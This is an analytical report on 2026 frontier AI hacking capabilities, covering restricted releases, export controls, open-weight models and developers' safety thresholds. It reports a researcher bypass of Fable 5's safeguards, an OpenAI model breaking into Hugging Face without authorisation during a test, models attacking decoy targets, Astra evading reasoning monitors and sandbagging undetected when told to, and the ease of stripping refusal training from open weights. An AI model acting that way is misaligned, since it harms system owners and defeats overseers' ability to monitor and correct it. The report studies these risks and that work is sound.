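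Garrity also found that the ledger listed 202 fixed flaws when Anthropic's headline figure was 421. He calculates that maintainers had fixed only 0.8% of 26,153 findings, but this comparison is harsh because most of the findings were candidates that no person had checked. His suspicion of careless counting was better founded, as Anthropic lowered three of its totals in November after discovering that many reported findings were duplicates.

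### Alarm, access and rivals

When a company calls its product too dangerous to sell, it also advertises the product's power. Security expert Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, calls the project "a fantastic PR move" and rejects the idea that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. He objects that Anthropic asks for trust while withholding the details. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without such models. It adds that Aisle claims to outperform Mythos in several tests, though Aisle sells a competing service.

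These critics mostly discuss finding flaws, while Anthropic's stronger evidence concerns exploiting them. The research group Epoch AI gathered about 15 security benchmarks to check for hype and concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in exploit development. Anthropic benefited from the publicity, but the model's ability to develop exploits, which worried the company most, seems to have been real.

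Anthropic deliberately gave access to only some organisations. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes organisations lobbying Anthropic for two months to be let in. On 2 June, Anthropic admitted 150 more organisations, bringing the total to about 200, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). The new groups came from 15 countries and included power, healthcare and communications organisations.

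Anthropic's best answer is that fixing widely used software protects people who never use the model. A school doesn't need Mythos if its browser installs a patch that Mozilla wrote using the model. This doesn't protect software that only one organisation uses, or anyone who can't keep up with updates. Three security organisations wrote in a joint report, cited by CyberScoop, that defenders were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term. Security companies among the partners, such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, also gained a tool that some of their competitors lacked.

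Lawfare calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and urges governments to prepare for a world in which anyone can run a model like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. Anthropic also expected similar models to spread, so the two positions are closer than they appear. Restricting release can still give defenders a temporary head start, which is worthwhile if they can use the time.

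### Fable 5, Mythos 5 and the export controls

On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that it had not built safeguards strong enough for a general release of such models and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. A week later, it decided that its safeguards were ready and launched one new model under two names. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, while Glasswing partners got Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards.

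According to Anthropic, misuse classifiers screen requests to Fable 5. If a request concerns cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or looks like an attempt to copy the model's abilities, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic set the classifiers to be cautious and said they intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions. It also began keeping customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse.

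Before the launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities, and found none. But the AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief first test. Anthropic aimed to make breaking the safeguards slow and expensive enough that it could catch offenders before they succeeded, and did not claim that the safeguards were unbreakable.

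On 12 June, three days after Fable 5's public release, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny both new models to foreign nationals anywhere, including those it employed. Anthropic couldn't check customers' nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent the order (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, identifies the legal basis as export controls.

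Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic says that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that all eight other models it tested could produce the same demonstration. If so, the bypass added almost no risk. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that if every developer had to withdraw a model over such a narrow finding, new releases would halt across the industry.

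Anthropic's argument is persuasive about that one incident but less reassuring about what other bypasses might unlock, since Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic got no detailed written reasons from the government, so outsiders can't tell whether the government had evidence of something worse.

On 26 June, the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, but kept the limits on Fable 5 (Fortune, 2026). The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change, Bove (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked more harmless requests. The company also promised the government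 earlier access to new models for testing. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls, according to Cybersecurity News (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could use it | Limits on cybersecurity work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations, and about 200 from June | Defensive use by chosen partners |
| 9 June | Fable 5 | Anyone | Opus 4.8 answers instead |
| 9 June | Mythos 5 | Glasswing partners | Blocking lifted |
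| 12 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Nobody | – |
| 26 June | Mythos 5 | Approved US organisations | Blocking lifted |
| 1 July | Fable 5 | Anyone | Stricter classifier |
| 6 October | Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | Security professionals accepted into one of three tiers | Reduced blocking |

The October scheme expanded Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and replaced hand-picked partnerships with applications. Glasswing members moved into its Specialized Access tier. Anthropic also limits the newer Mythos 5.2 to vetted organisations. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives the model's price as $40 per million output tokens, about a third of what Mythos Preview cost. As the price falls, keeping attackers out depends more on vetting and safeguards.

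### How long the head start lasted

The head start over other commercial models lasted about two months at most. By 12 June, GPT-5.5 was on general sale and roughly matched Mythos Preview in the AI Security Institute's tests, though it was still weaker at writing exploits on ExploitGym, especially with standard defences switched on. Later that month, Axios reported that OpenAI's specialised GPT-5.5-Cyber outperformed Mythos 5 on key benchmarks. Both OpenAI models ran on the company's servers, so it could still monitor and ban users.

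Models that anyone can download took longer to match Mythos Preview. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the best of them four to seven months behind closed models, which suggests they would catch up with Mythos Preview between August and November. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in mid-August the Chinese developer Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a downloadable model that scored higher than Fable 5 on a test of finding known flaws. The gap may have lasted longer in exploit writing, since the forecast by Cheng and colleagues implied that downloadable models would catch up in November at the earliest.

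By late August, Anthropic had counted 421 open-source patches, in addition to Mozilla's 271 and an unknown number in the partners' own products. The partners' fixes may well be the largest gain, since companies such as Microsoft and Apple can write a patch and send it to hundreds of millions of machines, but outsiders can't confirm this without a published total. Some of the open-source flaws would have been found anyway, as the OpenSSL case shows. The delay also gave Anthropic time to build the safeguards for Fable 5, so that it could sell the model's other abilities to the public.

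The head start therefore probably made well-staffed, automatically updated software safer, but did much less for volunteer projects. A longer delay would have helped those projects only if they had more people to write and check patches. Anthropic originally committed 25 times as much in credits for using the model as in donations to open-source security groups. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes a $35 million fund that Anthropic added in August to help open-source maintainers, with patching among its priorities. That money also comes as credits, which can pay for a model to draft a patch but not for a maintainer's time to review it.

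## GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro: releasing model weights

When the US government objected to Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic could switch the model off for every customer, but a developer can't do that once it has published a model's weights. In August, the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which came close to Mythos Preview in tests of exploit writing.

### What a developer gives up

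The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out that a developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban them, repair safeguards or withdraw the model. Each copy includes the model's refusal training, but users can often reverse it easily.

Z.ai's Hugging Face page for the model, *GLM-5.3*, shows 410,074 downloads in one month. It also lists 37 compressed versions and three that other people trained further. The number of users is probably much smaller than the number of downloads, because one organisation may download the same files many times. But Z.ai could not find all the downloaded copies, let alone recall them.

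GLM-5.3 is still too large to run on a home computer. Its 753 billion parameters need about 750 gigabytes of memory, even at one byte each. But an attacker can rent large enough machines, and the running costs are low. AISI estimated that one long attempt at its simulated company network cost $46 with the previous model, GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6.

### Z.ai's two-week delay

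GLM-5.2 caused some alarm when it came out in June 2026. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that it rivalled Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 as an agent at roughly half the cost. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found a larger gap in security work. GLM-5.2 scored 21% on ExploitBench, the test of exploiting flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, compared with 38% for Opus 4.8, 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Mythos Preview.

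On 14 August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks while it finished security assessments and strengthened its safeguards. It gave a few partners access first. Baptista and Chen of Reuters quote Gabriel Wagner of the consultancy Concordia AI, who believed this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying a release of weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that Z.ai's limits were temporary, while OpenAI and Anthropic still require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting flaws.

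Two weeks is enough time to test a model, but the backlog from Project Glasswing suggests it is too short to fix much of the software the model could attack. The work on safeguards also mainly benefited users of Z.ai's own service. The company had added filters for risky requests and monitoring of the model's work, but anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without them. Z.ai also promised to limit the most sensitive security functions to verified users, but it could enforce this only on its own servers unless it removed those functions from the published weights. Axios reports that the company acknowledged it could not control how people modified or used the model after release.

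### Emergent skill or practice?

GLM-5.3 is useful evidence on whether better reasoning brings better hacking, because Z.ai built it on the same base model as GLM-5.2. A base model is the result of the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. GLM-5.3's gains therefore can't come from a larger model or from more text in that stage. Z.ai attributes all of them to post-training, the later stages of training that include reinforcement learning.

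Z.ai describes the security skills as "emergent" and writes that they developed faster than it expected as it scaled up post-training. Axios, however, reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise security tasks in controlled environments. Baptista and Chen report Z.ai's explanation that it used longer and more varied tasks. All three accounts can be true if those tasks included security exercises that worked better than Z.ai had expected. But then "emergent" is misleading, because the model had practised the skill.

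Z.ai's published scores allow a comparison with other kinds of work. A rise from 5% to 15% is hard to compare directly with one from 75% to 85%, even though both are 10 percentage points, so the last column of this table shows how much the odds of success grew.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools (difficult academic questions) | 54.7% | 62.5% | 1.4 |
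| CyberGym (finding known flaws) | 77.2% | 84.5% | 1.6 |
| DeepSWE (programming) | 46.2% | 66.9% | 2.4 |
| ExploitGym (writing exploits in two hours) | 29 tasks, about 3% | 105 tasks, about 12% | About 4 |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 (long tasks on a command line) | 4.6% | 28.3% | 8.2 |

Exploit writing improved much more than flaw finding, but the largest gain came on Terminal-Bench, which isn't a security test. This somewhat supports Z.ai's account, because a model that gets better at long computer tasks in general should also get better at writing exploits, which takes many dependent steps. The small gain on academic questions fits the earlier finding that skill at self-contained problems poorly predicts skill at intrusion.

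The comparison still can't separate the causes, because post-training taught GLM-5.3 to reason, use tools and persist, and apparently also gave it practice on security tasks. Z.ai itself ran most of the security tests on GLM-5.3, and it chose which tests to publish.

Outside tests support the main claim, that exploit-writing ability more than doubled. Z.ai reported ExploitBench scores of 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and 54.4% for GLM-5.3. The British and American institutes also measured 24% for GLM-5.2, so Z.ai hadn't exaggerated the improvement by reporting too low a score for the older model. In October, Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 had more than twice its predecessor's ability to develop exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

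### Tests by Anthropic and others

In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber work. Twelve days later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic published a more alarming assessment, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They conclude that the model can build complete exploits without human help, as Mythos Preview can. Blanco (2026) reports one comparison in *GLM-5.3*, in which the model produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview.

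If both models made 410 attempts, their success rates were 12.2% and 13.7%. The difference of 1.5 percentage points has a margin of error of about 4.6 points, so Mythos Preview's lead could easily be due to chance. If the models attempted the same flaws repeatedly, the comparison would be even less certain. Fasano and colleagues also found that GLM-5.3's safeguards were weak.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial reason to warn customers about free models. Its conclusion that safeguarded Claude models resisted the same tests also promotes its own products. But Anthropic gains little by admitting that a rival's free model had nearly matched one it had considered too dangerous to sell, though this was easier to admit by September, when it had stronger models of its own.

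Other tests show clearer limits. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5, according to Z.ai's own figures. Irregular tested the model on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three of them at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. In separate tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions, which would be a particular problem for a novice who can't tell when an agent is doing the wrong thing.

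Software makers often publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update, which gives attackers time to study it. Epoch AI's *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes a test closer to a real attack, in which GLM-5.3 used such fixes to compromise six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 of computation. An attacker could have stolen private files and saved passwords from anyone who merely visited the attacker's web page.

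*GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026) adds that the model took 12 to 48 hours per version. In every version it also relied on the same unpublished flaw, so the six successes are not independent. Mozilla fixed that flaw on 27 October, after Epoch AI reported it. A similar attempt on Chrome cost about $100,000 and failed.

The Firefox result matters for marginal risk because it suggests that an older open-weight model that can't find many new flaws may still be dangerous if it can quickly exploit the ones that better models find and defenders fix. Projects such as Glasswing produce many fixes for it to study. However, Epoch AI's researchers set up the experiment, and a criminal would also have needed to get victims to visit the page and use what the attack collected.

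### How far open models lag

In July 2026, AISI estimated the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The July estimate comes from two comparisons. GLM-5.2 performed like Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, on short security tasks, and like Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier, on the simulated networks.

In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's combined index of security tests to estimate a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3. Barry's estimate and AISI's use different tests and models, so they don't show that the gap widened during the summer. AISI had warned that its estimate couldn't predict when open models would match the sudden advance of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

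A single figure for the lag also hides differences between skills. Six or seven months before August is January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Yet GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview in Anthropic's exploit test less than five months after the announcement, so it may have caught up faster at writing exploits than at other security work. A defender who worries mainly about exploits for newly published flaws should plan for a lag of less than five months.

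### One month without a known attack

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued on 6 October that the alarm had been excessive. More than a month after the weights were released, no serious attack had been publicly tied to GLM-5.3. Lambert reasoned that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Mythos and little had changed, so if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos in April, "the world would have been more or less fine". He thought there would have been more security incidents in that case, but that they would have accelerated existing trends rather than suddenly increased the risk.

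The absence of reported attacks is stronger evidence if the public would have been likely to hear of one. Suppose someone gives each of the claims below a 50% probability, then hears of no attack for a month.

| Claim about the first month | Chance of public evidence by 6 October, if true | Belief after hearing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers crippled major infrastructure with GLM-5.3 | 95% | 5% |
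| Criminals used it in several serious break-ins | 30% | 41% |
| Criminals used it to work somewhat faster | 2% | 49% |

The lack of reports is therefore good evidence that no catastrophe had happened, but it doesn't tell us much about ordinary crime. Lambert argued mainly against forecasts of catastrophe, so his argument is stronger than his critics may think. But few of those forecasts included a date, and a first month without reported harm doesn't rule out serious harm in the second year.

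There are also good reasons to expect little public evidence of lesser attacks. Investigations take months, and Anthropic's September account of misuse included operations from the previous December. More importantly, much of what the public knows about criminals' use of AI comes from companies that could read their users' conversations. Nobody has such records when a criminal runs a model on a rented server. A victim can recover the exploit but usually can't tell which model wrote it. humanxai (2026) cites a forecast by Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, that ransomware groups would be able to find and exploit bugs with open-weight models and leave no traces for the police.

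The attackers may also have been slow to switch from Claude and ChatGPT, which many still preferred in the summer of 2026. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, gives a reason to expect this to change. He argues that no single task holds back most of the criminal economy, but that a private agent could help with many at once. But Hughes, Collier and Thomas had found little sign that AI had transformed cybercrime.

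In late October, within weeks of Lambert's article, a rush of critical vulnerability disclosures, including flaws in the programming language PHP and the software platform GitLab, led people to speak of "Black October". The cryptocurrency exchange Binance then paused withdrawals because of a suspected theft of billions of dollars. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) wrote that he still largely stood by his argument but was "nervous about it". He no longer thought "fine" was the right word for the expensive changes ahead, and he gave more credit to the AI safety researchers who had soberly predicted a period of instability.

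None of these events is good evidence that GLM-5.3 caused more attacks. Researchers found the PHP flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, as The Next Web reported in October, and a disclosed flaw isn't an attack. Lambert points out that cryptocurrency companies had suffered large thefts long before GLM-5.3. Researchers at the security company Dream linked an automated attack on Taiwan's government to open-source AI agents, which does show that some attackers already used open tools. But that attack became public the week Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, about two weeks before anyone could download the model.

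Comparing how quickly attackers exploited flaws after a fix appeared, before and after August 2026, would be more informative than waiting for an attack attributed to GLM-5.3. Closed models could still explain part of any change.

### Defenders and concentrated power

Defenders sometimes need models that companies can't restrict. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate because leading American models refused to help, Axios reports. Investigators have to ask how malicious code works, and a hosted model may refuse because these questions resemble preparation for an attack. An organisation running an open-weight model can also keep confidential data on its own machines, and would not have lost its tools in the June shutdown.

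Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* argues that open models narrow the gap between attackers and defenders, since otherwise only a few rich organisations would have the best tools. Hugging Face makes money by hosting such models, but its own emergency is a real example. Z.ai made a similar argument when it launched GLM-5.3. It promised to audit selected open-source projects and said its models had already found more than 2,400 flaws. But more reports do little to help maintainers who already have a backlog.

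Other supporters of openness worry more about concentrated power than about security. In *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk as Open-Model Fight Escalates* (2026), Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute calls preventing a mass concentration of power the clearest argument for open models. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argues that restricting access leaves control with a few companies, reduces competition and distracts governments from funding long-term defences. In the same dispute, Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, wants more open American models, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei favours caution. Both companies have money at stake, since Nvidia sells the chips that run open models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

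The argument about power is a strong reason to have capable open models, but a weaker reason to publish every skill such a model has. Competition in office work, medicine or science doesn't depend on whether a free model can write browser exploits. The defensive argument applies more directly to exploit writing, because defenders often have to exploit a flaw to prove that it is serious. Vetted access could meet much of that need if developers approved applicants quickly and in large numbers, though a small charity or a foreign hospital may have reason to doubt that they would.

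Attackers and defenders can both use closed models, so open weights mainly add privacy and freedom from refusals. These are useful to an investigator with confidential files, but more useful to a criminal, who risks losing an account or being identified when using a closed model. For exploit writing in particular, this makes early release hard to justify while most defenders can get comparable help elsewhere. Release becomes easier to justify once another capable model is freely available, because withholding the next one then denies attackers much less.

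### Can a developer remove the dangerous part?

In October 2026, another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, reduced the offensive ability of its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, before publishing the weights. It was trying to keep the benefits of an open release with less of the danger.

Its predecessor, Kimi K3, had shown why this might be worthwhile. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers tests from July, shortly before the planned release of the model's weights. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step attack on a company network, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts. It was much further behind at writing exploits, achieving full control on none of the 41 V8 flaws, while the leading models did so on about 20. A successor with better reasoning could have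 closed much of that gap even if Moonshot had not been trying to close it.

K3.1 Pro remained a strong general model. Lambert (2026) calls its benchmark results "incredible" in *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings*, though people's reactions were mixed. Sebastian Raschka calculated in December that it was the best downloadable model and about three months behind the best public closed ones. Its high general scores suggest that a developer can reduce a model's offensive ability without ruining it for ordinary work, but they don't show how much offensive ability is left.

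Whether such a reduction lasts depends on how the developer achieves it. There are several possibilities:

- **Training the model to refuse** leaves the ability in place. Anyone who reverses the refusals gets it back.
- **Leaving out security practice** means that the model never develops some of the skill. Someone else would then have to supply the practice.
- **Training the skill out** falls between these, because a model may stop showing an ability without losing everything behind it.

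It is disputed whether GLM-5.3's "emergent" skills came mostly from security exercises or from general training on long programming tasks. If they came mostly from the exercises, a developer can avoid much of the danger by leaving those out. If general training was the main source, a developer that keeps the programming ability also keeps most of what an attacker needs, and a little further training might restore the rest.

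GLM-5.3 shows how much post-training can add. Z.ai more than doubled an existing model's exploit score without changing the base model. A well-funded group could try the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro, using public exploit benchmarks as training tasks. Training such a large model takes expensive computation and expertise, so a novice could hardly do it alone. But if restoring the ability cost $500,000, only the first group would have to pay, because others could download its version for free.

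The reduction also prevents little harm while GLM-5.3 is available for free, because an attacker can use that model instead. It matters more for abilities that GLM-5.3 lacks, such as reliably completing long attacks. To find out how well the reduction protects against those, independent testers would have to train the published model further on security tasks, not just run it. They could use budgets of perhaps $1,000, $10,000 and $100,000 and measure how much of the ability returns at each.

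## GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's postponed release

OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models private, so they can limit who uses a dangerous skill without having to remove it through training, which Moonshot tried to do with Kimi K3.1 Pro. They still have to decide when a skill is dangerous enough to limit, and when the limits are good enough to release the model. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public but reserved its strongest hacking abilities for approved users. In November, Anthropic announced that it was holding back new models because its protections against misuse were not yet good enough.

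### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

The Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for severe risks, has two capability thresholds for cybersecurity, each triggering stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives the current wording of the higher threshold. A model reaches a threshold by meeting either of the two conditions in that threshold's column.

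| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting flaws | Automates the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | Finds unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems and writes working exploits of all severity levels, without human help |
| Whole attacks | Automates operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Devises and carries out new strategies against hardened targets, given only a broad goal |
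| When OpenAI must have strong safeguards | Before release | Before release and during development |

Neither definition measures how much a model helps a beginner. A model could help many people write simple malware without reaching either level, because simple malware doesn't have to exploit new flaws or get into well-defended systems. But a Critical model would make advanced attacks easier, since it wouldn't need a person to guide each step.

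A Critical rating doesn't forbid a release. Under the rules that applied to o1, OpenAI scored a model's risk with its safeguards already in place. It now rates what the model can do, then judges separately whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". The decision therefore depends heavily on what counts as "sufficiently", which OpenAI's account of Astra doesn't quantify. OpenAI's hazard risk index for Codex was crude, but it assigned a decision to each combination of severity and probability.

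### Anthropic's policy has no threshold for hacking

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that could sabotage important work, and one concerns AI that automates research. None concerns cyberattacks. Anthropic explains that the policy covers only the most catastrophic risks and that the company handles others elsewhere, for example through its rules for customers.

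One of the weapons thresholds would suit malware well because it defines uplift for people with limited skill. It applies to AI that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds". OpenAI's cybersecurity definitions include nothing similar. Applying such a threshold to malware would be difficult in practice because a developer would need trials with people, and RAND's trial was out of date before RAND published it.

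Anthropic has also made its promises more flexible. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and it now separates the company's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following if others don't. It argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. It does promise to delay if it builds a model that can automate AI research and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, but only while it believes it has a significant lead.

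Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, normally make the final decision. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, they also need approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board. This is a sensible precaution, because any developer could abuse the argument by pointing to its rivals' models and concluding that one more adds little risk.

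### Why OpenAI rated Astra Critical

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, which was still in development, had Critical abilities. It paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent, including during training. OpenAI had used the same cautious standard of evidence in February, when it first treated a model as High.

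By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes two main kinds of evidence. In the rebuilt version of ExploitBench, which used 20 recent flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, Astra found and used two previously unreported vulnerabilities. When experts tested it against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, it built a complete attack that broke out of the browser and ran commands on the computer, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of the operating system.

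These results are strong evidence of skill, but a few successes against browsers and one operating system don't obviously count as success against "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI had other test results and may have chosen the higher rating partly as a precaution. The UK institute's network test later supported the rating, although Irregular had found that Astra could not compromise fully hardened targets.

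OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning.

### Misuse and unauthorised action

OpenAI distinguishes between the danger of a person misusing a powerful model and the danger of the model itself doing something harmful that nobody authorised. The two need different safeguards. A perfectly obedient model would still carry out a criminal's instructions, and banning criminals would not prevent a model from breaking into a system while working for an honest customer.

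The July break-in at Hugging Face, which began during a security test, was a case of unauthorised action. Fried (2026) reports in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that OpenAI had switched off its normal safeguards for the test and believes they would have prevented the attack. Holding back a release would not have prevented the break-in, since no customer was involved.

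OpenAI justified Astra's release with safeguards against both dangers:

| Danger | Safeguard | OpenAI's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Training the model to refuse | Refused 91.5% of requests in tests of ways around its rules, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Misuse | Classifiers, later checks on accounts, and stricter refusals for suspicious users | Repeated tests with known and new tricks |
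| Unauthorised action | Training the model to respect limits | Never attacked decoy targets, while GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of tests |
| Unauthorised action | Monitors that read the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task | Same approach as for internal use, but the model can sometimes evade the monitors when told to |

The share of requests that got past refusals fell from 41% to 8.5%, which is a large improvement, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and the other safeguards may catch the attacker first. Still, refusals alone would not stop a persistent person, as RAND's participants had found with older models. Refusals may be most useful for keeping attackers trying long enough for OpenAI to notice them.

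The count of zero in the decoy test also looks impressive, but the true rate could be higher. OpenAI based the test on the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the benchmark its agents had been running in July. A model that never misbehaves in 100 tests could still have a true rate of about 3%. Models may also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested.

The monitors are the least reassuring of these safeguards. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning, and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI's testers told Astra to deliberately do badly in an evaluation, the monitors didn't detect this. OpenAI found no sign that the model hid messages in innocent text, and stresses that the failures mostly came from tests in which people asked it to evade monitoring. Astra also received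 about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks. However, fewer flags are weaker evidence of good behaviour if a model has become better at hiding misbehaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that it needs ways to check a model's behaviour besides reading its reasoning.

### What the public got

Astra's public version could help with defensive tasks such as reviewing code for flaws, but OpenAI blocked it from creating exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. A small group of testers got the advanced abilities first. OpenAI planned to extend access through Daybreak Blue, the defensive level of its programme for approved security professionals.

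OpenAI warned that its monitors might slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. ChatGPT users may have to approve a flagged action before the model continues, while in software that uses OpenAI's programming interface, the task stops. Fried reports that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would also prevent some agencies and businesses from fixing their own security weaknesses.

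Graded access makes sense if most people don't need a model's dangerous capabilities. An accountant or a web designer loses almost nothing when Astra refuses to write an exploit, but security researchers lose a lot, so they are the users whose identities and purposes OpenAI has to check.

### GPT-6 Cyber

On 5 November, OpenAI went further for those researchers by introducing GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that the model outperforms Astra on most security tasks. OpenAI first offered it to a few approved customers in Daybreak Red, the access level for people who simulate attacks, and planned to give it to the other customers at that level over the following weeks.

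OpenAI trains its Cyber models to be better at security work and to refuse less of it, so it depends more on checking who gets access. Anthropic took a different approach in June with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which were the same underlying model with different safeguards. GPT-6 Cyber is also some evidence that specialised training can still add hacking skill beyond what comes from general progress, although a model that refuses less will score better even if it has learned nothing new.

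OpenAI's researchers used the model to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in Firefox. They also developed working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. The total was more than five times that of a July study using GPT-5.6 Sol. The Linux exploits work only for someone who already has ordinary access to the machine.

The results support both sides of the argument about access. Defenders benefit from learning about 588 flaws before criminals do. But open-source maintainers had been fixing only about three of Anthropic's reported flaws a day. At that rate, fixing all 588 would take more than six months, though the Linux kernel's maintainers may work faster because it has more developers than most projects. Until they finish, anyone who obtained the model could use it to look for the same flaws.

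### Anthropic's three delays

Anthropic's chief executive announced the company's decision on 30 November in an essay about slowing AI development. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that stopping completely is neither feasible nor desirable, but that developers should slow down enough to stay safe. The essay describes three separate delays, which several news reports merged:

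| What Anthropic held back | Main concern | Condition for going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks | Theft of the weights, and how well the model behaves | Enough progress by January, or a longer delay |
| General release of new frontier models | Misuse by customers | Better misuse classifiers |
| Full internal use of one frontier model | Misuse, and unauthorised action by the model | More testing, with stronger monitoring and controls |

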